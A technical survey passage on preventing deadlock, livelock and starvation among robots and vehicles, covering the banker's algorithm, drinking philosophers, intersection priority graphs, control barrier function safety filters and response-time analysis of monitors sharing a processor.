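
A central controller can waste less space if it knows what each agent holds and what else it may need. Before it grants a claim, it checks the consequences:

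1. It assumes that it has granted the claim.
2. It looks for an agent that could get everything it still needs from what is free.
3. It assumes that this agent finishes and releases everything, and then looks for another agent that could finish.
4. If every agent can finish in this way, it grants the claim. Otherwise the agent has to wait, even though the resource is free.

Computer scientists call this the banker's algorithm. In the example, Red is in aisle X and Blue asks for aisle Y. If the controller granted the request, each would hold the aisle the other needed, and neither could finish. The controller therefore refuses, Red passes through both aisles, and Blue follows.

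The controller prevents deadlock by allowing only states from which all the agents can finish in some order. The first agent in that order can always get the resources it needs, and once it finishes, so can the next.

The check refuses fewer claims than the priority ceiling rule does. If Blue needed only Y, the controller would let it enter Y while Red was in X, because Blue could finish and leave. Under the ceiling rule, Blue would have to wait because its priority is lower than the ceiling of X.

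St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem* describes a simple controller, a waiter who hands out the last shared chopstick only if at least one philosopher is then certain to finish eating. According to the page, the waiter can become a bottleneck in a large system, and fairness depends on how the waiter chooses. Every agent also has to ask the controller for resources and stay within its declared needs, but a robot given a new destination mid-job may need an aisle that the controller did not allow for.

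### Dining and drinking philosophers

In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork, nobody can eat. Edsger Dijkstra generalised the problem from a ring to any network of neighbours in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*.

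Chandy and Misra (1984), in *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, solve the general version without a controller. They start from the observation that a deterministic rule cannot choose between parties that are identical in every respect. Something has to distinguish them, but if it never changes, the same party may always lose. Their solution is to give one party in each pair of neighbours precedence over the other, and to change the precedence with two rules:

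- A party may change precedence only by giving way to all its neighbours at once.
- After a party with precedence over all its neighbours has won a conflict, it must give way to all of them within a finite time.

Suppose the order of precedence is Red, Amber, Blue. After Red's turn, Red moves to the end, and the order becomes Amber, Blue, Red. After Amber's turn, it becomes Blue, Red, Amber.

No loop can form when a party gives way to all its neighbours. Any new loop would have to pass through that party, which now has precedence over nobody. Every party also gets a turn. Chandy and Misra define a party's depth as the length of the longest chain of parties with precedence leading to it. A party at depth 0 has precedence over all its neighbours, so it goes next if it wants to. A party at depth 1 waits only for neighbours at depth 0, which go and then give way. The same argument applies at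 every greater depth.

The forks let each philosopher apply these rules without knowing the whole network:

1. At the start, every fork is dirty. The philosophers hold the forks in an arrangement that leaves no loop of precedence, for example with each fork at the neighbour with the lower identity number.
2. A hungry philosopher asks for every fork it lacks.
3. A philosopher who is not eating hands over a dirty fork on request and cleans it first, but keeps a clean fork.
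4. A philosopher with all its forks eats, which makes them dirty.

A philosopher holding a clean fork has precedence over the neighbour who shares it, but the neighbour has precedence if the fork is dirty. A hungry philosopher therefore keeps its clean forks until it has eaten. Chandy and Misra prove that every hungry philosopher eventually eats, provided that every meal ends and every message arrives.

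The dining philosophers model is too restrictive when neighbours do not always need the same resources. For example, two robots may share several aisles but need different ones at a given time. In the drinking philosophers model, neighbours share bottles as well as forks, and a thirsty philosopher needs only some of the bottles, so two neighbours can drink at the same time from different bottles.

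The forks now only settle disputes over bottles. A philosopher keeps a requested bottle if it needs the bottle and is either drinking or holding the fork it shares with the neighbour who asked. Otherwise it hands the bottle over. A thirsty philosopher also becomes hungry, so by the dining proof it eventually holds all its forks. Its neighbours must then give up the bottles it needs as soon as they finish drinking, and it drinks. Each drinking session takes an average of at most four messages per neighbour.

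The philosophers can request all their forks at once. Under a fixed order, they would have to take them one at a time. The blogger enomem, in a post also called *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, identifies this as a drawback for jobs that need many locks. Welch and Lynch, in *Synthesis of Efficient Drinking Philosphers Algorithms*, later showed that the drinking method works on top of any correct dining method, so a designer can substitute a faster one. The course notes *Resource Management* instead put all requests in a single order, using priorities taken from the agents' clocks.

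These proofs are about computing processes, and they assume that every process follows the rules. Even a philosopher who never wants to eat has to answer requests. A robot that breaks down while holding a fork can leave its neighbours waiting forever. The designer also can't use a fixed ranking, because Red drops behind its neighbours after each turn, however urgent its next job is.

### Exit space and braking distance

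In the dining philosophers problem, a waiting philosopher can return a fork it has not yet used, but a vehicle always occupies some piece of floor or road and may be unable to stop before it enters the next piece. In a warehouse, the forks should therefore represent reservations for pieces of floor, and before a robot enters a stretch with no place to wait, it should hold all the reservations for that stretch.

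A vehicle approaching a crossing at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore start braking 12.5 metres from the stop line if it does not yet have permission to enter. If it passes that point without braking, refusing permission can no longer keep it out of the crossing.

Even with permission to enter the crossing, a vehicle also needs room for its whole length on the far side before it passes the stop line. If the road beyond is full, the vehicle will stop in the crossing and block traffic that isn't headed for that road. Until there is room, its backup action is to stop at the line, where it doesn't occupy space that the crossing traffic needs.

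### Rules of the Road

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) adapts the drinking philosophers problem to cars that need time to stop. Its protocol covers cars on a grid of streets with traffic lights at every intersection. Time advances in steps, and each car occupies one grid point between moves.

On each step, the cars take turns in an order based on position. Among cars travelling in the same direction on the same street, those further ahead go first. Cars side by side have equal precedence, and cars on different streets have no order between them. The order cannot contain a loop, because going from each car to one further ahead never leads back to the first car.

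Each car chooses an intended action using a ranked list of ten rules, with safety and traffic law above progress. Two intended actions conflict if the cars would overlap, or if the car behind could no longer brake safely. The backup action is to brake fully in a straight line until the car stops.

Lane changes need a further rule, because two cars side by side may want the same space. Suppose car A is in the left lane and has to move right before its turn, while car B is in the right lane, slightly behind:

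1. A checks whether B could make enough room by braking fully. If not, A may not ask and has to stay in its lane.
2. If B could make room, A sends it a conflict request.
3. The cars compare their token counts. A car's count rises by one on every step in which it makes no progress towards its destination, and returns to zero when it does.
4. The car with more tokens wins, and the identity number breaks a tie. If A wins, B brakes and A changes lanes, provided that the move is still safe. If A loses, it stays in its lane.

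A car may conflict with several others at once, and it has to win against all of them. Cai and colleagues prove that at most one car wins in each such group.

By the safety theorem, no two cars ever collide if every car follows the protocol and starts at a separate point with a safe backup action. The proof extends the argument for a single monitored agent to all the cars at once. Braking is always safe, and the protocol allows another action only if it causes no collision and leaves every car able to brake safely. The theorem holds however heavy the traffic is, but it assumes that messages always arrive correctly and that traffic lights separate cars on crossing streets.

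The progress theorem has a much stricter condition. Let $M$ be the number of grid points in the smallest loop of streets, not counting intersections, and $N$ the number of cars in the whole network. Every car eventually reaches its destination if

$$N < M - 1.$$

The proof begins with streets that lead out of the network, where cars can always leave, and works back to the streets that feed them. On a loop, the condition guarantees at least one empty point. The car behind it can move up, leaving an empty point for the next car, so every car gets a chance to move. The tokens ensure that a car waiting to change lanes eventually wins, because its count keeps rising while the count of each rival that moves returns to zero. The theorem also requires red lights long enough for waiting cars to change lanes, and at most two lanes in each direction.

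In dense traffic, a loop of streets can fill up completely. If the front car on each street wants to continue round the loop, each waits for space on the next street and none of them can move. Every car still has a safe backup action, because it can stay stopped. The tokens can't clear the jam because they only decide which car gets a free space, and there are none.

The limit is very low for a real city. If the smallest block has 40 points around it, the theorem covers at most 38 cars, however many blocks the city has. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative because it allows for the worst possible positions and destinations. They simulated more cars than the limit allows, with 100 runs on each of three maps, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 steps, an average of 77 per cent of the cars had reached their destinations on the straight-road map, 36 per cent on the map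 of small blocks and 43 per cent on the map of large blocks. The runs were probably too short to show whether all the remaining cars would have arrived.

Both theorems hold only if every car follows the protocol, and the model has no pedestrians or cyclists. The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), still guarantees progress only in sparse traffic. It adds that explicit rules allow blame to be assigned when a car breaks them.

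### Priority graphs for intersections

Some intersection systems give every vehicle an exact timetable. If a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian, it misses its slot and the plan is no longer safe. In *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots*, Gregoire (2014) plans only the order in which robots pass and leaves their speeds open. Each robot follows a fixed path and never reverses. For every two robots whose paths cross, the plan sets which goes first, and these decisions form a priority graph.

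If the graph has no loops, the robots can always get through. Gregoire proves this by sending them across one at a time, starting with the robot that gives way to nobody. If the graph has a loop, whether the robots deadlock depends on where their paths cross. Three robots whose paths cross close together will deadlock if 1 goes before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1, like four cars that each give way to the right. If the crossing points are far enough apart, the same kind of loop may not cause a deadlock, because a robot can clear one point before it has to wait at the next.

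Gregoire gives an exact test. Let $B_{ij}$ be the set of arrangements in which robot $j$ has entered the area it shares with robot $i$, or gone past it, before $i$ has cleared it, although $i$ has priority. A priority graph is feasible exactly when, for every loop $C$ in it,

$$\bigcap_{(i,j)\in C} B_{ij} = \varnothing.$$

No arrangement of the robots may break all the priorities in a loop at once. Some priority graphs meet this condition only if the robots slide past each other with no gap, so Gregoire also calculates the safety margin that a graph allows.

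By a further theorem, robots cannot deadlock as long as they respect a feasible graph. A robot may therefore brake at any time for an unexpected obstacle, and the others wait or continue according to the same order. Progress still requires the braking robot to drive on eventually.

Robots that cannot stop instantly have to look further ahead. In *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (Grégoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle, 2013), each robot checks what would happen if it accelerated for one time step while all the others braked as hard as they could, and then every robot braked to a stop. If this would cause a collision with a higher-priority robot or violate that robot's priority, the robot brakes now. Otherwise it accelerates. The paper proves that every robot crosses without a collision if the graph is feasible, all the robots can brake safely at the start,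 and the time steps are short enough. The proof covers only the intersection, so a designer still has to make sure there is room on the roads beyond.

All robots must respect the graph in these proofs. Qian, Gregoire and colleagues (2014), in *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection*, relax this for human drivers, who don't know the graph. They assume that drivers obey traffic lights, do not overtake and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The controller gives a human driver a green light in either of two situations:

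- Every higher-priority vehicle is on the same path or has already cleared the area where the paths cross.
- The driver is in a line of cars behind an autonomous vehicle, and no vehicle from outside the line has a priority between theirs.

In a line like this, the autonomous vehicle gives way on behalf of everyone behind it, so the drivers respect the graph without knowing it exists. The theorem for mixed traffic rules out collisions but does not prove that everyone gets across. The system's controller avoids loops simply by ranking each newly admitted vehicle below all those already admitted.

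### Keeping a free place in every ring

*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves progress for warehouse vehicles on one-way lanes at much higher densities than *Rules of the Road* allows. The warehouse floor consists of crossings joined by lane segments. Each segment has room for at least two stopped vehicles, and only the front one can leave. A deadlock forms when every segment in a ring is full and each front vehicle is waiting to enter the next segment.

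A planner proposes routes and an order at each crossing, and a component called the guard checks every move. The guard works like a safety monitor, except that the bad event it prevents is a deadlock. Before a vehicle moves into a new segment, the guard does the following:

1. If the segment is full, it refuses the move.
2. If the segment would still have a free place afterwards, it allows the move.
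3. If the move would fill the segment, it looks at where the front vehicle there wants to go. If that segment is also full, it looks at the front vehicle there, and so on.
4. If this chain leads back to the segment the vehicle wants to enter, it refuses the move. If the chain reaches a free place, an exit or the segment that the vehicle is leaving, it allows the move.

This is a safe-state check that follows a single chain instead of examining every vehicle. Lin and colleagues note that the exact check is intractable in general (NP-hard) but easy when every resource has room for two vehicles. The guard checks route changes the same way, because a new destination can also create a circular wait.

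Traffic keeps moving even when the guard refuses a vehicle. If a vehicle from outside may not take the last free place in a ring, the vehicle just behind that place in the ring can take it. This leaves a free place behind that vehicle, so the gap travels round the ring as in *Rules of the Road*. Unlike in that paper, the guard preserves the gap, so the proof does not need a low limit on the total number of vehicles.

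The planner's order can cause a deadlock of its own. If every crossing waits for a particular vehicle to go first, those vehicles can end up waiting for each other even though every segment has room. In OpenRing, an order therefore expires after a set time $T_f$, and the crossing then serves whichever permitted vehicle could reach it earliest. Let $D_0$ be the longest time that a vehicle with permission needs to clear the crossing and let the next one get ready. Once disturbances end, at least one vehicle gets permission to move on or leaves the floor within every interval of

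$$T_f + D_0.$$

If no more vehicles enter, the floor eventually empties.

Lin and colleagues simulated three planners on eight floors, with orders that never expired. The planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs, including 37 of the 42 with PIBT, whose proof assumes that robots complete every move on schedule. With OpenRing, none of the 126 runs deadlocked. In a larger test, up to 1,108 vehicles were on the floor at once without a deadlock.

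The simulations also included a floor with a roundabout, where vehicles already on the roundabout went first, as they do on many roads. Every run deadlocked because vehicles whose exits were full waited on the roundabout until it filled up.

The guarantee limits how much traffic a floor can carry. Vehicles may stop unexpectedly, so a segment can accept only as many as it can hold. Otherwise, a vehicle could get stuck in a crossing. A segment with $B$ places that takes at least $T_s$ seconds to drive through can carry at most $B/T_s$ vehicles per second. For example, a segment with two places and a four-second minimum can carry at most 30 vehicles a minute.

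The guarantee requires all vehicles to obey the guard and keep their distance, but it holds even if the planner is wrong, late or switched off. It applies to the floor as a whole and does not limit how long any one vehicle waits. It excludes two-way single lanes and segments with room for only one vehicle, so it does not cover aisles X and Y as they stand. The designer would have to make them one-way and long enough for two vehicles, or use one of the claiming schemes.

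Another proof allows movement in both directions but also depends on free space. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots normally steer with a learned policy. When a small group gets stuck, a planner takes over those robots while the others continue to follow the policy. The planner clears the deadlock in a finite number of steps if a solution exists and every connected part of the area around the group has at least two empty cells.

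## Preventing standstill between continuous safety filters

Robots can reserve space in advance only if the floor can be divided into sections, such as aisles and crossings. Open space often can't be divided this way, so each robot relies on a safety filter that adjusts its speed and direction many times a second. When two robots meet, each filter slows its own robot, and both can stop even though neither holds a reservation it could release.

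### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h(x)$, gives every state $x$ a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For two robots that must stay a metre apart, $h$ can be the distance between them minus one metre. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When the robots are far apart, $h$ is large and the limit is loose. When $h$ reaches zero, it may not fall any further. If $h$ starts positive, it never drops below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so it never becomes negative.

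The filter then looks for the permitted command nearest to $\hat u$, the one that the task controller proposes:

$$\min_u \ \lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt) shows that a computer can solve this problem in real time for groups of robots. The guarantee assumes that the robots move as the model predicts and that a permitted command always exists.

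The task appears only in the quantity to minimise, so standing still forever can be a correct solution.

### A head-on meeting

Robot 1 is at $x_1$ and drives right, and robot 2 is at $x_2$ on the same line and drives left. Each has to get past the other. Their velocities are $u_1$ and $u_2$, positive to the right, and they must stay a distance $D$ apart. Then

$$h = x_2 - x_1 - D, \qquad u_2 - u_1 \ge -\gamma h.$$

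The limit applies to both robots together, so the designer has to decide how they share it. With equal shares, each robot may approach at no more than half the permitted rate:

$$u_1 \le \frac{\gamma h}{2}, \qquad -u_2 \le \frac{\gamma h}{2}.$$

Each robot can obey its half by measuring the gap, without knowing what the other will do. But once both limits take effect, $h$ shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$ and each robot's speed is $\gamma h/2$, so both speeds fall to zero along with the gap.

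The designer could instead give robot 1 priority and robot 2 the whole burden. Robot 1 keeps its speed, and robot 2 has to obey

$$u_2 \ge u_1 - \gamma h.$$

As $h$ approaches zero, robot 2 has to back away as fast as robot 1 advances. The table shows both arrangements for $\gamma = 1$ per second, with each task controller commanding 1 metre per second and $h$ starting at 2 metres. "Forwards" means towards the robot's own goal.

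| Time (s) | $h$ (m) | Equal shares: each robot (m/s) | Robot 1 has priority: robot 1 (m/s) | Robot 1 has priority: robot 2 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 forwards | 1.00 forwards | 1.00 forwards |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 forwards | 1.00 forwards | 0.26 backwards |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 forwards | 1.00 forwards | 0.73 backwards |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 forwards | 1.00 forwards | 0.99 backwards |

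Priority ends the standstill, but robot 2 moves away from its goal for as long as robot 1 keeps approaching. Priority also fails if robot 2 cannot retreat. Robot 2 has to start reversing when $h$ is 1 metre. If there is a wall right behind it, it can only stop, and robot 1 covers the remaining metre in one second. Robot 1 then has to brake to avoid a collision, and both robots are at a standstill again.

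Dividing the allowed approach speed unequally does not prevent standstill on its own. If robot 1 may approach at $0.9\gamma h$ and robot 2 at $0.1\gamma h$, both speeds still fall to zero, and the split only changes where the robots stop. Robot 2 gives way only if its limit depends on robot 1's actual speed.

A central computer that chooses both commands at once can use weights instead. Suppose it weights changes to robot 1's command three times as heavily as changes to robot 2's. When $h$ reaches zero, both robots move at the weighted average of the two commanded velocities, $(3 \times 1 - 1 \times 1)/4 = 0.5$ metres per second in robot 1's direction. With equal weights, the robot with the higher commanded speed pushes the other back, which rewards exaggerated commands just as unchecked claims of urgency reward exaggerated claims.

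### When standstills form and whether they last

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that the head-on standstill also occurs when robots are free to move in two dimensions. If two robots start on the line through their goals, and each goal lies beyond the other robot, filters with equal shares always bring them to a halt, however aggressive either task controller is. Both robots first move freely, then one filter takes effect, then the other, and the distance between them shrinks to the safety margin. Neither the controllers nor the filters produce a sideways velocity, because the robots and their goals all lie on one line.

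Three robots with identical controllers get stuck in the same way if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the opposite side. In general, a robot is stuck when the pull towards its goal exactly balances the push from the robots at the safety margin. The number of contact patterns in which a whole group can be stuck grows quickly with its size, from one for two robots to four for three and 18 for four.

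Two robots get stuck only in positions so exactly aligned that a random position has zero probability of being one of them. Standstills can still be common, because robots may drift into a stuck position from elsewhere. This depends on whether the stuck position is stable, meaning that the robots return to it after a small push.

The head-on standstill is unstable in open space. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites an analysis by Jankovic, Santillo and Wang that identifies it as a saddle point, which attracts the robots from some directions and repels them in others. This fits experiments by Grover and colleagues, in which two wheeled robots got stuck only if they faced each other perfectly. Sensor noise made that hard to arrange, so the researchers had to start the robots in a deadlock. But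 three real robots got stuck on their own, and someone had to intervene.

Other standstills are stable. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a robot that has to get round a fixed obstacle, which could equally be another robot that has stopped. The controller tries to reduce a measure of the distance to the goal at the origin:

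$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(6x^2 + y^2).$$

A round obstacle of radius 1.5, centred at $(0, 3)$, lies between the robot and the goal. The robot can get stuck at the top of the obstacle, at $(0, 4.5)$. Sliding sideways along the edge would reduce $y$ but increase $x$, and because $x$ has six times the weight, $V$ would rise, so the controller steers the robot back. Even a robot that starts well to one side, at $(4, 4)$, fails to reach the goal. The stuck point is stable for this obstacle if the weight on $x$ is above 3. Below that, a small push sends the robot round the obstacle.

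Retuning the filter does not solve the problem. According to *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024), the choice of barrier function for a given safe set does not affect the stuck points or their stability. It affects only how fast the agent approaches the edge of the set, as $\gamma$ does in the head-on example. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable stuck points can exist for a large class of task controllers and filter settings, and can even form a continuous line or region. So a designer has to change the task controller or add something to the filter.

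Reis and colleagues add a constraint that rotates $V$ as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never points straight into the obstacle's edge. They prove that this removes every point on the edge where the robot could get stuck, provided the robot can move in any direction and the barrier function is convex. The theorem covers only one robot, so it does not show what happens when two robots both use the method.

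### Small disturbances and keeping to one side

The simplest way to end a standstill is a small random disturbance. This works on an unstable standstill if there is room to pass, but the robot will return to a stable one. Grover and colleagues object that the deadlock may recur even after a disturbance ends it, because the same filter is still in control, and that the disturbance can break the safety rule. Adding the disturbance to the task controller's command avoids the safety problem, since the filter still checks the result.

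Two robots that swerve at random may swerve into each other's path, so Wang and colleagues have every stuck robot add a velocity to the left of its intended direction. Robots that meet head-on then circle each other clockwise. Keeping right would work equally well if every robot did it. If several neighbours hem a robot in, the method loosens the limit on one side and tightens it on the other. Eight real robots using these filters swapped places in a confined space without colliding.

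The accompanying proof shows only that a stuck robot starts moving again while remaining safe. It does not rule out livelock, and if the filter permits no command, the robot stays where it is. Keeping to one side also does not help in a corridor too narrow for two robots, where one has to wait outside or back out.

Grover and colleagues prove a stronger result for small groups. Once two robots are stuck, a separate controller rotates them around each other at exactly the safe distance until they have swapped places, and then they drive on to their goals. The method also works for three robots in a triangle, but it needs enough free floor space for the rotation.

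A standstill can lead to a collision if the filter is a neural network. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that deadlock occurred with every barrier-function method tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. The stuck vehicles eventually reached states outside the range in which the filters had been evaluated, and then collided. A rule that turned the vehicles away from each other for 100 time steps ended the deadlock.

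### Five agents in a crowded arena

*Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) compares ways of dividing responsibility for avoiding collisions without a keep-to-one-side rule. Jankovic and Santillo simulated five round agents of radius 2 in a circular arena of radius 11, with 100 random sets of starts and goals. Every run still unfinished after 100 seconds was in gridlock.

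| Filter | Runs in gridlock | Runs in which an agent had no permitted command | Average time of finished runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer chooses every command | 0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Every agent takes the full burden | 3 | 27 | 17.4 |
| Every agent takes half | 4 | 32 | 17.3 |
| Every agent plans for all five | 4 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Every agent plans for all five and corrects its predictions | 0 | 0 | 12.8 |

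Giving every agent the full burden can cause a collision, because each agent checks its own acceleration as if the other were not accelerating. Two agents on crossing paths can each find it safe to speed up when it is not safe for both to do so.

Equal shares avoid this as long as every agent can do its half. In one example, two agents pass a stationary agent from opposite sides. The stationary agent has no permitted command, so it brakes as its backup action, which has no effect because it isn't moving. The other two still rely on it to move out of the way, and they hit it.

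In the most successful method without communication, each agent plans moves for the whole group, compares its predictions with what the others did, and corrects for the difference at the next step. The method requires measurements of the other agents' accelerations. Jankovic and Santillo prove that the planning problem always has a solution in the safe set, but not that the agents always reach their destinations.

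They then enlarged the safety margins to prevent the violations they had seen. With the full-burden filter, gridlock rose from 3 runs to 11. A designer who widens a margin after a near miss should therefore retest whether the agents can make progress.

### The Distributed Simplex Architecture

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give every agent its own task controller, backup controller and monitor, as in the Simplex design for a single agent. The agents do not communicate their plans. For agents $i$ and $j$, the limit on $h$ has the form $Pu_i + Qu_j \le b$, and the architecture splits it equally:

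$$Pu_i \le \frac{b}{2}, \qquad Qu_j \le \frac{b}{2}.$$

The two halves add up to the original limit, so the pair stays safe if each agent obeys its own half. Since a collision always involves a pair, the whole group is safe if every pair is safe.

Only the backup controller has to satisfy the split. While the task controller is running, the monitor computes how far $h$ could fall in one time step if the agents made the worst possible moves. If $h$ could become negative, the monitor switches to the backup controller, which tries to increase the agent's distance from danger as quickly as possible. The monitor switches back only when $h$ is large enough to stay nonnegative through several such steps.

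Mehmood and colleagues prove that the group stays safe whichever agents are using their backups. They assume all agents follow the same design, start in a recoverable state, sense their neighbours accurately and make decisions simultaneously. The backup controller must also have a permitted command, and tests by Jankovic and Santillo suggest that it may not have one in a crowd. Their half-burden filter, which splits responsibility the same way but uses a different barrier function, was left with no permitted command in nearly a third of runs.

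Progress cannot be guaranteed agent by agent in the way safety can. An agent can keep its half of a safety limit whatever its neighbours do, but it may be unable to reach its goal unless they move.

In the head-on meeting, this design could produce a livelock. The backup controllers would move the robots apart until the monitors switched back to the task controllers, which would then drive the robots together again. A simulated electricity network showed a similar cycle. As the voltage neared its upper limit, the monitor switched to the backup controller, which lowered the voltage until the monitor switched back.

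The simulations of moving agents show that agents can still make progress under the architecture. In a flock of 15, the backup controllers were active only 2.47 per cent of the time on average, and the flock settled in about 18 seconds. Without the architecture, it took 40 seconds and violated the safe distance several times. But members of a flock try to move together, so their goals rarely conflict. In a harder test, four agents on collision courses passed through a series of waypoints without coming too close. That was a single run, so it gives little evidence of how often agents would get stuck.

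### Adding a progress condition

Another approach gives the filter a second constraint that makes the robots arrive at different times. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* introduced one such method, SMG-CBF, in 2023. If two robots are equally far from a doorway and moving at similar speeds, SMG-CBF changes one robot's speed until one is moving twice as fast as the other.

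Gouru, Lakkoju and Chandra (2024), in *LIVENET*, build a similar condition into a neural network whose last layer is a safety filter. Robot $i$ assumes that robot $j$ will keep its speed and heading. If their paths cross, it works out how long each will take to reach the crossing point:

$$t_i = \frac{d_i}{v_i}, \qquad t_j = \frac{d_j}{v_j},$$

where $d$ is the distance to that point and $v$ the speed. If robot $i$ would arrive first, the filter requires $t_j - t_i \ge 0$, so that it stays ahead. If it would arrive second, the inequality is reversed and it has to stay behind. This amounts to a ranking by expected order of arrival, which the robots work out without communicating. The condition changes only their speeds, so they can stay on their intended paths.

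The researchers tested LiveNet in simulation with two robots, at a doorway and at an intersection that each had room for only one robot at a time. They ran each scenario 50 times with LiveNet and five other methods:

- LiveNet and SMG-CBF got both robots through every time.
- MPC-CBF, which plans ahead and avoids collisions but has no progress condition, deadlocked every time.
- Three other learned controllers collided every time.

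These perfect scores are less informative than they look because the 50 runs of each scenario were practically repeats of one situation, with the successful methods' finishing times varying by 0.0 seconds. A better test varied the robots' starting positions, headings, speeds and goals at the doorway. In that test, LiveNet succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and SMG-CBF in 16. LiveNet also calculated each command more than ten times as fast. However, its training data came from variations of the same doorway and intersection, and for each variation the researchers had to hand-tune the controller that generated the data.

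The ranking cannot order two robots that would arrive at exactly the same time. SMG-CBF requires the designer to choose which robot goes faster. LiveNet relies on a slight bias that its network learned from start and goal positions. This worked in these tests but does not guarantee that two robots will choose different roles.

Gouru and colleagues also state a theorem that their constraints guarantee progress. The proof relies on an earlier result that a filter of this type keeps its constraints satisfied. Satisfying the constraints at most preserves the order of arrival and doesn't ensure that the robot in front will keep moving, so the evidence that robots reach their goals is experimental.

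### Preferences instead of a fixed order

Rostomyan and colleagues put the ranking into the quantity that the filter minimises. Their controller handles robots on straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. A central computer collects the robots' positions and speeds and chooses all their accelerations. For every pair of robots, the designer sets two numbers, $q_{12}$ and $q_{21}$. With two robots, the cost then includes the term

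$$u_m(q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the accelerations and $u_m$ is the maximum deceleration, a negative number. If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to give way. This happens before the robots are close enough for the safety constraint to take effect, whereas ordinary weights on the two commands would make no difference until then.

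The paper proves that the robots cannot all be stuck at rest before any of them has cleared the zone. The proof requires that the task controllers command every robot to accelerate when all are at rest, and that the preferences favour one robot over each of the others. When every robot is at rest, the safety constraint places no limit on acceleration, so the cost determines the accelerations and at least one robot starts moving. The controller can relax the safety constraint slightly to make this possible, and a larger safety margin compensates.

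In simulation, two robots started from rest 30 metres from the centre of the zone, and reversing the preferences reversed the order in which they crossed. When the favoured robot was made to brake to a halt 10 metres before the centre, the other robot, which had been giving way, went first. Under a fixed crossing order, it would have waited indefinitely. When the favoured robot broke down inside the zone, the other stopped at the edge. These demonstrations used only two robots, so they do not give a success rate for larger groups or varied starting conditions.

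The theorem also doesn't cover the remaining robots once the first has cleared the zone. The designer could cover them by ranking the whole group without loops, so that one of the robots still waiting is always favoured. But the lowest-ranked robot could still wait indefinitely if new ones with higher preferences keep arriving.

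## Preventing starvation

A robot can wait forever behind higher-ranked ones even if the ranking has no loops and every other robot keeps moving. When monitors share a computer, a designer can check in advance, with a short calculation, whether the lowest-ranked one will get enough processor time. But agents wait for other agents to get out of the way, which can take any length of time, so designers can't rule out starvation in advance and usually change the ranking as the system runs.

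### Monitors that share a processor

Suppose a drone's computer runs three monitors, and a higher-ranked monitor can interrupt a lower-ranked one at any time. Each monitor has to finish before its next run is due.

| Monitor, highest priority first | Starts every | Runs for up to |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 20 ms | 8 ms |
| Geofence | 50 ms | 15 ms |
| Battery | 100 ms | 20 ms |

Response-time analysis finds the longest time $R_i$ that monitor $i$ can take to finish, counting interruptions:

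$$R_i = C_i + B_i + \sum_{j\ \text{above}\ i} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j.$$

Here $C$ is a monitor's run time, $T$ its period, and $B_i$ the longest time that lower-priority jobs can delay monitor $i$ by holding locks. The half-brackets round up, so the fraction gives the number of times monitor $j$ can start before monitor $i$ finishes. Because $R_i$ is on both sides, the designer starts with a trial value, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until it stops changing. For the battery monitor, with no locks, this gives:

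| Trial value (ms) | Collision monitor (ms) | Geofence monitor (ms) | Battery monitor (ms) | Result (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 × 8 | 1 × 15 | 20 | 43 |
| 43 | 3 × 8 | 1 × 15 | 20 | 59 |
| 59 | 3 × 8 | 2 × 15 | 20 | 74 |
| 74 | 4 × 8 | 2 × 15 | 20 | 82 |
| 82 | 5 × 8 | 2 × 15 | 20 | 90 |
| 90 | 5 × 8 | 2 × 15 | 20 | 90 |

The battery monitor therefore always finishes within 90 ms, at least 10 ms before its deadline. If the collision monitor's run time rises to 10 ms, the battery monitor takes exactly 100 ms. At 11 ms, the three monitors need $5 \times 11 + 2 \times 15 + 20 = 105$ ms of processor time in every 100, so the battery monitor misses its first deadline by 79 ms and then falls further behind. At 14 ms, the two higher-ranked monitors use the whole processor and the battery monitor never runs.

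Waiting for locks can also use up the spare time. Suppose the geofence monitor needs the three locks from the earlier example, which low-priority jobs hold for 4, 6 and 9 ms. Its worst-case blocking time $B$ is then 9 ms under the priority ceiling protocol and 19 ms under plain priority inheritance. With the ceiling protocol, the geofence monitor finishes within 40 ms and the battery monitor within 99 ms. With plain inheritance, the geofence monitor could take up to 58 ms, which is past its deadline.

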